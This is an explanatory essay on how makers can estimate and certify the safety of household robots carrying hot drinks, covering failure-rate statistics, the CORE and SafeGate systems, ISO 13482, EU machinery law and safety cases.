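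None of this measures safety, since a robot can get stuck on a carpet without harming anyone. To include safety, the maker could add a state called "spilled on somebody" to the model and give every link a probability of leading there. The calculation would work as before, but somebody would have to find those probabilities.

### What a year in one home adds

Suppose again that a robot carries four hot drinks a day. The table applies the zero-failure rule to one home, assuming deliveries are independent and the home doesn't change.

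| Time without a spill | Deliveries | Spill rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 28 | Above 10% |
| 30 days | 120 | Above 2.5% |
| One year | 1,460 | Above 0.2% |

After a year without a spill, the true spill rate could therefore still be twice the threshold of 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate meets the stricter threshold of 5 in 10 million would take the household more than 4,000 years without a spill. If the home changes so much every three months that older data no longer apply, the robot never has more than 365 relevant deliveries, and the upper bound on its spill rate stays at about 0.8 percent.

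The same year of trips is more than enough to measure common problems. If the robot gets stuck in the hallway on 10 percent of its trips, 1,460 trips are enough to estimate that rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. If the rate is estimated separately for four times of day, the margin for each is about 3 points.

Dividing the route into links does not help with rare harms. If a delivery uses ten links and the robot has crossed each of them 1,460 times without a spill, the maker can bound the spill rate on each link at 0.2 percent. Adding the ten bounds gives 2 percent per delivery, ten times the bound from counting whole deliveries.

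Protection is weakest in the first weeks, because the robot has hardly any local data and the family is not yet used to it. In the home with the trailing oxygen tube, where 5 percent of deliveries end in a spill on somebody, the chance of at least one such spill in the first week is 76 percent. Local data would soon show that this home is dangerous, but only after spills had happened.

A trial period with an empty cup would be safer. At 40 rounds a day, the robot would complete 2,995 rounds in about 75 days. But rounds a few minutes apart are not independent, and a round past a sleeping dog at three in the morning is weak evidence about rounds at teatime. The maker could also reasonably start from data collected in other homes, but this assumes that the new home resembles them, so the maker again has to say which population of homes the data represent.

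### Monitoring a listed assumption

Some checks work from the first day because they need no local history. Aniculaesei, Arnsberger and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, combined a deterministic proof with a monitor. Before operation, a program checked every possible run of a simple model and confirmed that the robot always stops in time if no obstacle exceeds an assumed top speed. During operation, the monitor compares observed speeds with that assumption, and the robot brakes if something nearby moves faster.

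The team built the monitor for a simulated delivery robot that assumed a top speed of 0.2 metres per second. A similar monitor would suit the wheeled household robot, whose proof assumes that people and pets move at up to 2 metres per second. It would reduce the harm from a broken assumption only if it detected the violation far enough away. If a dog runs toward the robot at 4 metres per second and the monitor detects this at least 2.8 metres away, the robot can still stop before contact. If the dog comes round a door frame 2 metres away, it can reach the robot while the robot is still moving.

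Such a monitor also checks only what an engineer has listed. It measures speed, and a wet floor has none.

### From a camera image to a boundary

CORE, the system for a four-legged robot whose trials Tsai and colleagues cite, needs no list of hazards for the site where it operates. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues designed it to work without a map or site-specific rules (*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, 2026).

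First, a vision-language model receives a camera image and general instructions about hazards. It describes safe and unsafe areas with four terms: on a surface, near an object, around a hazard, and between objects that form a barrier. In a corridor with a wet-floor sign, for example, it should classify the floor as safe and the area around the sign as unsafe. The model has to write a short justification before its answer. When the researchers removed this step, its accuracy fell from 91 to 61 percent for safe areas and from 85 to 77 percent for unsafe ones.

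A second model then finds the named objects in the image and marks their pixels. For "around", the program widens the marked area by a fixed number of pixels, so the margin in metres depends on how far away the object is. For "between", it fills the gaps between the objects, such as traffic cones. It then removes the unsafe pixels from the safe area.

Next, the program uses depth measurements to map the pixels onto a floor grid of 20-centimetre squares. It counts the safe and unsafe observations of each square, and includes the square in the safe set if at least half of them were safe.

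A control barrier function keeps the robot inside the safe set while changing its planned movement as little as possible. The robot may always stand still, but when it is one metre from the edge of the set, it may approach the edge at no more than 25 centimetres per second.

Two details of this design would matter in a home. The program discards observations less than 3 metres away, because close objects block the camera's view, and those more than 7 metres away, because depth estimates become unreliable. Many kitchens are not much more than 3 metres across, so the program could discard most of what the robot observes there. The counts also make the map slow to change. If a patch of floor has appeared safe in ten images and somebody then spills water on it, the robot will not treat the patch as unsafe until it has appeared unsafe in more than ten further images, assuming that each image adds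 the same number of observations. Ravichandran and colleagues leave environments that change over time to future work.

### Twelve simulated tasks and a real robot

The researchers tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, a hospital and an outdoor residential area. In six tasks, the robot's ordinary controller tried to do something unsafe:

- enter an area closed off with cones
- pass within a metre of a working forklift
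- drive into the area around a wet-floor sign
- go too close to a person
- take a kerb instead of the ramp
- cut across grass

The other six tasks were harmless, such as driving down a narrow aisle, and tested whether CORE would interfere unnecessarily. The robot attempted each task five times from different starting positions.

| Method | Harmless tasks completed | Unsafe tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
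| CORE, given the correct rules in advance | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| CORE | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Rules written by a language model before the start | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

These results are strong evidence that a robot needs to interpret what it sees, since avoiding obstacles prevented none of the unsafe behaviour. General rules written in advance helped only where the hazard was obvious. CORE performed nearly as well as the version that already had the right rules.

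In one hospital trial, the wet-floor sign was clearly visible in the image, but the model listed only a trash can and a table and reported that there were no hazards. It recognised the sign in the other four trials.

On a real four-legged robot in a laboratory, CORE handled 13 of 15 unsafe attempts and 13 of 15 harmless ones correctly. Obstacle avoidance alone again prevented none of the unsafe attempts.

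Two failures in 30 simulated attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 20 percent, even if all the attempts are treated as independent. The attempts covered only six unsafe situations, none inside a home.

### The certificate for nine runs in ten

Ravichandran and colleagues also prove a bound on how often CORE lets the robot enter an unsafe area. Let r be the distance to the nearest hazard that the robot has not detected. They define

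D = c / (r + ℓ),

where c and ℓ are positive constants. D grows as an undetected hazard gets closer, and reaches c/ℓ on contact. New images tend to reveal hazards, which lowers the average value of D. The proof uses Ville's inequality, a theorem about quantities that are never negative and do not grow on average. The probability that such a quantity ever reaches ten times its starting average is at most one in ten. If the robot moves slowly enough to keep the average of D at or below a tenth of c/ℓ, it therefore enters an undetected hazard in at most 10 percent of runs.

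The proof assumes that the robot detects every hazard before entering it, so a new image never reveals that the robot is already in an unsafe area. This is reasonable for cones in a warehouse aisle, but not for a glass that a child drops at the robot's feet.

The calculation also needs a detection probability. The vision-language model identified unsafe areas correctly in 85 percent of 100 images from the experimental settings, and the researchers used 75 percent to be cautious. At its top speed of 0.35 metres per second, the robot takes 11.4 seconds to cover 4 metres. The researchers assumed about 3 seconds per image, which allows three images before the robot arrives. In a simplified calculation that treats errors as independent, the model misses the hazard in all three with a probability of 0.25³, or 1.6 percent. They measured a delay of 4.4 seconds, which leaves time for only two images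 and raises the probability to 6.3 percent. Both figures are below the 10 percent that the certificate allows.

Independence matters far more than the delay. If the model does not recognise a kind of hazard, more images of it may not help. The paper's main text sets aside a third of the allowed risk for contexts in which detection fails. Its appendix, which contains the calculation, sets aside none and calls this choice "not conservative". The appendix also gives the other extreme, in which the model always fails in a quarter of contexts and works perfectly in the rest, and the guarantee falls from 90 percent of runs to 75 percent.

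The assumption can even change which model seems safer. The researchers also tested a smaller, faster version of the same model. The last two columns below are calculated from their measurements for a robot that takes 11.4 seconds to reach a hazard.

| Model | Time per image | Unsafe areas identified | Images before arrival | Hazard missed, independent errors | Hazard missed, persistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
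| Smaller | 2.2 s | 67% | 5 | 0.4% | 33% |
| Larger | 4.1 s | 85% | 2 | 2.3% | 15% |

The smaller model is almost six times better than the larger one when errors are independent, but more than twice as bad when they persist. Both are compressed open models that fit on one graphics card. Stronger models would probably miss less, but their makers would still need to know whether the remaining errors persist.

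### Which contexts the certificate averages over

The 10 percent is an average over contexts and environments, but the paper does not define the population of either. The detection probability comes from images of warehouses, hospitals, streets and a laboratory, in proportions the researchers chose for their experiments.

Suppose a model identifies 95 percent of wet-floor signs but only 20 percent of trailing oxygen tubes. If 90 percent of the hazards in the test images are signs and the rest are tubes, its measured detection rate is 87.5 percent. In a home where the only hazard is a tube, the rate is 20 percent. Even with three independent images, the robot would miss the tube in all of them about half the time.

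The certificate describes a robot heading straight for a hazard, which most deliveries do not involve. If only 1 delivery in 100 leads toward a hazard, a 10 percent error rate on those deliveries means 1 error per 1,000 deliveries overall. The rate of harm would be lower, because entering an unsafe area often harms nobody. But the 1 in 100 depends on P, so somebody has to measure it in the homes where the robot will work.

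### The right rule and a way to follow it

In an October 2026 position paper, Tsai and colleagues argue that checks during operation should establish that a protection is both valid and viable. A protection is valid if the robot is enforcing the right rule for the current context and for what has happened so far. It is viable if the robot still has a safe way to follow that rule.

They illustrate validity with the robot that is interrupted while rinsing paint out of a dark cloth. The cloth may still be dirty even if a record lists it as cleaned, since the robot may have made the entry when it started rinsing. They propose that the robot remember the restriction on using the cloth, which cloth it applies to and the evidence needed to lift it. The restriction stays in force through any number of other tasks until the robot has checked that same cloth. If the evidence is missing, the robot can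 wash the cloth again, take another one or ask.

Tsai and colleagues also describe a test for this. A tester presents the same folded cloth and pale chair several times, but varies whether the robot verified the cleaning, was interrupted or merely recorded it as complete. The tester measures how much washable paint ends up on the fabric. A robot that acts the same way every time is not using the history, however well it interprets the image. Placing similar cloths nearby would show whether the robot has kept track of the right one. CORE would not pass this test as it stands, because it infers its rules from what the camera shows.

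Viability depends on how early the robot identifies which rule applies. The household robot needs 1.5 metres of clearance with an empty cup, but 3.3 metres with a full one. If it detects that the cup is full when somebody is already 2 metres away, it may have no safe way to follow the correct rule, because a hard stop could throw tea at the person and a gentle one could end in a collision.

Recovery actions can also become unsafe when the task changes. When robots in the STRANDS project got stuck on carpet, they commanded higher speeds from their motors. That is reasonable for an empty robot, but one carrying tea might lurch as it came free.

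Slow reasoning makes viability harder to maintain. A person walking at 2 metres per second covers almost 9 metres in the 4.4 seconds that CORE's model needs for one image. Tsai and colleagues therefore suggest adding a fast layer that reacts without waiting for the slower model. They add that this layer must still receive enough context, such as whether the cup is full, and must enforce the same rule as the slower model.

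The paper reports no experiments, and its argument depends on the robot having enough information, time and control to act safely. These conditions help a maker find where a design can fail, but they do not yet give a failure rate. To get one, the maker would also have to show how often validity and viability both hold, which varies from home to home.

### What a detector of unfamiliar situations can guarantee

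The maker can add a detector that raises an alarm whenever a situation differs too much from those in the robot's data. Conformal calibration can control the detector's false alarms, since ordinary deliveries are easy to record. Missed detections are much harder to control, because the maker has no representative sample of situations that nobody has anticipated.

Without further assumptions, no useful limit on misses is possible. Any detector must let some situations pass, or the robot would never move. If those include all the dangerous situations in a certain home, the detector misses them all. For example, an oxygen tube might look just like the lamp cables that the robot has safely passed many times. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves more generally that no method can guarantee better performance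 than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar data will occur.

A tester can make such assumptions explicit by staging examples. If a detector catches all 300 independently chosen examples, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its miss rate is below 1 percent for situations drawn in the same way. This is worthwhile evidence, but it covers only the kinds of situation the tester thought to stage.

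The resulting risk is

share of deliveries with an unfamiliar danger × miss rate × chance of harm after a miss.

If 1 percent of deliveries involve such a danger, the detector misses 10 percent of them and half of the misses cause harm, the risk of harm is 0.5 per 1,000 deliveries. The first two percentages depend on the home. A detector that catches nearly every unusual object may still miss most unusual movements, so its miss rate could be much higher in a home with a puppy than in one with odd furniture.

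Making the detector more sensitive reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Suppose 1 in 1,000 deliveries involves an unfamiliar danger, and the detector catches 90 percent of these while raising a false alarm in 5 percent of the others. A household with four deliveries a day would have about 73 false alarms a year and only one or two real ones, so many families would start ignoring the alarm.

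Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in CORE. Their calculation uses an average error rate and does not measure how uncertain the model is about each image. They describe developing vision-language models that can estimate this uncertainty as an open research problem.

### Slowing down and asking for help

Defenders of these methods can reply that a robot's failure to notice something need not cause serious harm. A robot that always moves slowly near people does less harm when it misses something, and one that asks whenever it is unsure does not have to resolve every doubt itself.

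There is a good case for slowing the robot down. At half of CORE's top speed, it would take 22.9 seconds to cover 4 metres, enough time for five images at the measured delay. If detection errors are independent and the robot has a 75 percent chance of detecting a hazard in each image, the chance of missing it in all of them falls from 6.3 percent at top speed to 0.1 percent. Halving the speed also cuts the braking distance to a quarter and, in the simple spring model, halves the force that the robot's own motion adds to a collision. An 8-metre tea delivery would take 46 seconds instead of 23, a delay few people would mind.

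However, extra images do not help with a hazard that the model never recognises, and a slow robot does not prevent a running child from hitting the mug. Slowing down reduces several risks at once without any knowledge of P, but how much it reduces them depends on which risks a home contains.

Asking for help depends more directly on detection. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which examines each spoken or written command before the robot acts. A language model checks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards, first in the command alone, then in the surroundings, and then in the information it has about the person. If asked to bring hot coffee to somebody's daughter, the system should detect that her age is unknown.

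SafeGate then applies fixed rules. It rejects a command that poses a severe hazard nothing can prevent. If critical information is missing, it asks the user for it. If it identifies a hazard for which its library has no safety conditions, it waits until somebody adds them. Otherwise it authorises the command and, during the task, monitors conditions that can make the robot stop. In tests that included 230 written commands, SafeGate accepted far fewer unsafe or defective commands than existing methods did, while accepting most harmless ones.

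SafeGate's last rule authorises a command by default if the language model flags no hazard and outputs no question, which limits what the method can guarantee. Asking questions in cases of uncertainty does not protect against mistakes made without uncertainty, such as identifying an oxygen tube as a harmless cable.

Help also has to be available. In the 2015 deployments of the STRANDS project, the robot asked people to push it free after its bumper was pressed, and 177 of 325 attempts succeeded. Conference slides by Lacerda and colleagues include an earlier result from one office, where the predicted chance of completing a navigation task was higher when people were likely to be present, because they could help the robot. The robot also needs somewhere safe to put the tea while it waits for an answer, and somebody who lives alone and cannot easily stand up may be unable to help it.

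The maker could set the robot to ask many questions in its first month in a home and fewer later, once it has a record there. But 30 days without a spill only rule out spill rates above 2.5 percent, so the record alone would not justify asking fewer questions.

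## What standards and safety cases accept without a distribution

A company can sell a service robot without writing down a scenario distribution. It lists the ways the robot could hurt somebody, judges how serious and how likely each one is, adds protective measures and documents the result. International standards describe this procedure, and for some machines European law requires an outside body to check the result. The procedure works reasonably well when engineers can list the hazards, but it leaves the estimate of each hazard's probability largely to the company's judgement.

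### From intended use to protective measures

The main safety standard for service robots is ISO 13482, which builds on ISO 12100, a general standard for machine safety. Under ISO 12100, the maker begins by stating the intended use. For the household robot, this might be carrying hot drinks across level indoor floors for adults. The maker must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning unintended uses that result from predictable human behaviour. For example, owners will fill the mug to the brim, and children will try to ride the robot.

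Next, the maker lists the hazards. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the draft of a new edition, lists significant hazards in an annex and has clauses on extreme temperatures, collisions, instability while carrying loads, and autonomous decisions. The maker estimates each risk from the severity and probability of the possible harm. If a risk is too high, the maker first tries to remove it by changing the design, for instance by putting a lid on the cup. If that is not enough, the maker adds safeguards, such as a sensor that stops the robot near people, and uses warnings in the manual only for the risks that remain. The maker then tests the measures and repeats the procedure until the remaining risk is acceptable.

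A probabilistic proof combines the residual risk from all scenarios into one number. Here the maker can judge each hazard separately and need not add up the risks. An assessor might accept a hazard that causes harm in 1 of 20,000 deliveries, but forty such hazards add up to 2 in 1,000.

The draft also mainly covers human safety, so it gives a scalded dog less weight than the failure function f used so far. It excludes robot toys, cleaning robots and lawn mowers, among others.

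The current edition dates from 2014. National standards bodies voted on a draft of its replacement in autumn 2024, and ISO registered the final draft on 24 July 2025. In June 2026 ISO still listed it as in the approval phase. The new edition drops the clauses on robots that carry people, covers wearable robots in more detail, and adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and the use of lifts. None of the main changes that ISO lists concerns how often hazards occur in homes.

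### What the reliability figures measure

ISO 13482's strict reliability requirements apply to faults in the robot's safety functions, which are protective measures that the control system carries out, such as stopping the robot when somebody comes close. The draft follows two standards for control systems, ISO 13849 and IEC 62061. The required reliability depends on how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how possible it is to avoid. ISO 13849 expresses reliability in performance levels from a to e. At level d, a function must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

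A dangerous failure is a fault that prevents the function from working when somebody needs it, such as a broken sensor or a stuck brake. A household that orders four hot drinks a day, at five minutes per delivery, uses the robot for about 122 hours a year. At one dangerous failure per million hours, the robot would have one about every 8,000 years.

In the home with the trailing oxygen tube, the sensor may work as specified but be unable to detect anything so thin. In that case the sensor has no fault, so the robot can spill a drink on somebody there every five days without affecting the performance level.

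An earlier stage of the procedure does consider how often hazards occur, but only roughly. Under ISO 13849, a hazard that could cause a serious injury people can hardly avoid requires level d if they are exposed to it rarely or briefly. If they are exposed often, it requires level e, which is ten times stricter. A maker who expects few dogs in hallways may therefore build a less reliable stopping function than one who expects many. In both cases, the standard limits how often the function breaks down, regardless of how the dogs behave.

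The draft also takes some data from general machinery standards, such as ISO 13855 for the speed at which parts of the body approach a machine. A footnote instructs makers to consider whether such data suit the robot's intended users, especially elderly people and children.

### Robots that fall over without power

Cutting the power is a good fallback for many machines, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on somebody. Some humanoids weigh almost 200 pounds (90 kilograms). In a July 2026 article in the Indian newspaper Mint, Michele Silva of the engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warned that such a robot "can fall over and crush you".

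A separate standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover robots that need active control to keep their balance. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* limits the scope to workplaces that are closed to the public or restrict public access. It excludes household robots and gives ISO 13482 as an example of a standard for robots outside industry.

The text was at the committee draft stage in June 2026. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that the project was approved in May 2025 on a 36-month schedule, with publication planned for about May 2028. She called this fast for a standard.

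Other recent standards do not fill the gap for homes. ISO 10218-1, the 2025 standard for industrial robots, excludes service robots and consumer products (ISO, 2025). EN IEC 62849, a European standard for household robots, describes tests of mobility, navigation and energy consumption but sets no safety requirements (iTeh Standards, *New Standard Sets Performance Testing for Household Robots*, 2026). The maker of a home humanoid therefore has to rely mainly on ISO 13482. The draft of that standard has clauses on mechanical stability and on instability after a collision, but ISO did not write them specifically for machines that fall over when the power fails.

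### Safety functions that learn

The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions. It requires assessment by an independent body for six higher-risk categories, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*. One category is safety components that use machine learning to ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". If a household robot's person detector triggers the emergency stop and keeps learning in customers' homes, its maker cannot certify the detector without independent assessment.

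The regulation is less clear about a detector that the maker trains in advance and then freezes. The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour, so the term might also include systems that learn only before sale. Most machine-learning systems in use learn this way.

The regulation also requires self-evolving control systems to keep a machine within its defined task and movement space. This is manageable for a robot that only delivers drinks in a flat, but the maker of a general household robot would first have to decide what "defined task" means when owners can ask for almost anything.

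AI-based safety components in machinery were also due to come under the AI Act's high-risk rules, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to remove machinery from the direct scope of those rules. The European Commission instead has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation, according to Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, which criticises the resulting gap. An independent assessor can examine the maker's evidence in the meantime, but the Machinery Regulation specifies neither a risk threshold θ nor a population of homes in which to test.

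### A safety case for the hot-drink robot

Fixed requirements are harder to write for robots that do many different things. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, gives the maker more freedom. Its main claim rests on smaller claims, each supported by evidence such as a proof or a test, and the maker states the assumptions under which the evidence applies.

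In Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive*, Andrew Johnston of the chip designer Imagination Technologies says that some standards exclude AI from functions that need high integrity. He says newer ones are attempts to find a credible way to use AI as part of a safety assurance case. The article lists UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as a key framework.

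Suppose a maker wants to claim that its robot, using a cup with a lid, scalds somebody in fewer than 1 in 1,000 deliveries. A short safety case with invented test results could look like this:

| Step | Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot never drives into anyone | Computer-checked proof | People and pets move at up to 2 m/s, and the robot can brake at 1 m/s² |
| 2 | Braking or a bump from a person causes a scald in fewer than 0.3 in 1,000 deliveries | 10,000 deliveries without a spill, each with hard braking and a hard bump | The lid is shut, and real bumps are no harder |
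| 3 | Faults in the sensors and brakes add less than 0.001 in 1,000 | Reliability calculation at performance level d | The owner has the robot serviced on time |
| **4 (no distribution)** | **The assumptions in steps 1 to 3 fail in fewer than 0.5 in 1,000 deliveries** | 6,000 rounds with cold water in 40 employees' homes, with no assumption broken | **Customers' homes resemble the employees' homes** |
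| 5 | The robot scalds somebody in fewer than 1 in 1,000 deliveries | Sum of the rates in steps 2 to 4 | There is no other way to scald somebody |

The rates add up to about 0.8 in 1,000, which is below the threshold. But the zero-failure rule supports the 0.5 in step 4 only if the maker drew the 6,000 rounds independently from customers' deliveries. They come from 40 homes that the maker chose because its employees live there. Even if the 40 homes were a random sample, up to 7 percent of homes could still regularly break an assumption.

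The proof, the bump test and the reliability calculation do not depend on how often anything happens in homes. In the bump test, the testers bump the robot every time, and the reliability calculation covers faults that arise inside the machine.

Step 5 has a weakness too, because the list of assumptions may be incomplete, as it was for the lamp cord and the glass pitcher.

Writing out the argument makes step 4 easy to challenge. An assessor can demand a random sample of customers' homes, or the maker can limit the stated use to serviced flats it has inspected. But an assessor who considers the employees' homes representative enough can accept the step as it stands.

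### Probabilities for a caregiver robot

It is possible to give each part of such an argument a probability and calculate an overall figure. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, do this for an imagined robot in a care facility for older people. A caregiver asks the robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods. A language model turns this into a plan, which passes through three layers of checks:

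- The user layer compares the plan with the caregiver's request and the facility's rules before the robot observes its surroundings.
- The operational layer checks whether the current conditions are ones for which somebody has certified the robot. It blocks the visit to Room 15, for example, because of a clinical procedure there.
- The functional layer limits distance, speed and force while the robot moves.

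Each layer guarantees something that the next one assumes, hence the name "assume-guarantee". Bensalem and colleagues give the layers success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, and combine them in several ways.

| What the calculation assumes | Calculation | Probability that all three layers succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how failures overlap | 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 | At least 0.770 |
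| Failures are independent | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 | 0.787 |
| Each check makes later failures less likely | 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 | 0.857 |

The last calculation uses conditional probabilities. For example, 0.94 is the probability that the operational layer succeeds given that the user layer has succeeded. The result is exact if the inputs are right, even if the layers are not independent.

The paper also wrongly lists 0.830 as a lower bound. It assumes a 2 percent chance that any given pair of layers fails together and gives 0.826 as the exact value. The formula behind 0.830 does not subtract the probability that all three layers fail together, so it gives an upper bound.

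Even in the best result, 0.857, about one task in seven violates at least one guarantee. This is far more than 1 in 1,000, although many violations, such as entering a room during a rest period, would not injure anyone.

The numbers also describe different populations. The 0.95 draws on results from two systems. One found 90.1 percent of the relevant rules in tests on web tasks. The other prevented every hazardous action in experiments with embodied agents and over 90 percent of unsafe runs in programming tasks. The 0.90 starts from a test in which language models failed to detect about 12 percent of questions outside their assigned subject, and Bensalem and colleagues assume a purpose-built checker would do a little better. The 0.92 is their own estimate, informed by experiments with several kinds of robot.

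None of these figures comes from rounds in a care facility. Multiplying them gives the probability of a safe round only if they all refer to the same rounds. A chatbot's ability to detect an off-topic question is also little evidence that a robot will detect a clinical procedure in Room 15. Bensalem and colleagues call the estimates illustrative and do not claim to certify a real robot. They also acknowledge that an agent's successive steps are not independent and that a new language model would require new estimates.

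A facility could replace the borrowed numbers by recording its own rounds. It would measure how often the plan was right, how often the operational check was right when the plan was, and how often the robot moved safely when both were right. Multiplying these three rates would estimate how often all three happen together at that facility, as long as its residents and routines stayed similar.

### Limits on the machine and its tasks

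Robot makers often describe their safety measures as limits on the machine itself. Most of the examples in Mint concern factories, warehouses and hospitals, although some companies plan to sell humanoids for homes eventually. Agility's robots work inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory. Cobot's wheeled robots move at walking speed and have arms with limited grip strength. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base to keep its robots from falling. Neura Robotics says its 176-pound humanoid tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself.

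Like the force limits described earlier, these measures reduce harm without any knowledge of P, but they do little to prevent spills.

The maker of a home robot can also restrict its tasks. If the robot does not carry open containers of hot liquid, the maker no longer has to estimate how often a dog will run in front of it while it carries a cup of tea.

Remote supervision is another option, but it makes the test results harder to interpret. If human operators prevent nine spills out of ten, a spill rate of 0.5 in 1,000 with supervision corresponds to 5 in 1,000 without it. The maker would need new evidence before letting the robots work alone. It would also need a fallback for a lost connection, and families willing to let remote operators see into their kitchens.

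### The comparison with kettles

Defenders of current practice can argue that requiring a scenario distribution for a service robot would hold it to a stricter rule than other household products, which manufacturers have always sold without one. Kettle makers, for example, don't calculate how often toddlers are in the kitchen. They reduce the hazards they know about, with features such as an automatic shut-off, and recall kettles when accidents reveal a defect.

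Critics can reply that a kettle stays where somebody puts it, and that an adult who picks it up can see a toddler nearby and wait. This judgement prevents many accidents and adapts to each home without anyone having to model the home. When a robot carries the kettle, the maker's software has to make these decisions. Washing machines also act on their own, but they repeat the same few actions, so engineers can check each one. A general household robot chooses among far more actions, and some of the accidents it could cause have no precedent, so a hazard list compiled from past accidents would miss them.

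Unlike kettle makers, robot makers can learn from their products' logs and correct the software in every home at once. With 10,000 robots making four deliveries a day, an accident that happens once in a million deliveries would occur about every 25 days. But if the robots spill on somebody in 1 of 1,000 deliveries, the same fleet would cause 40 spills a day. A maker relying on this kind of learning should therefore start with far fewer robots. At the same spill rate, 100 robots would cause a spill every two or three days.

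The comparison with kettles is fair for a slow robot that carries only lidded cups of lukewarm tea, because it can do little harm whatever it decides, but it is much less convincing for a robot that might carry a pan of hot oil past a toddler to fulfil a user's request.
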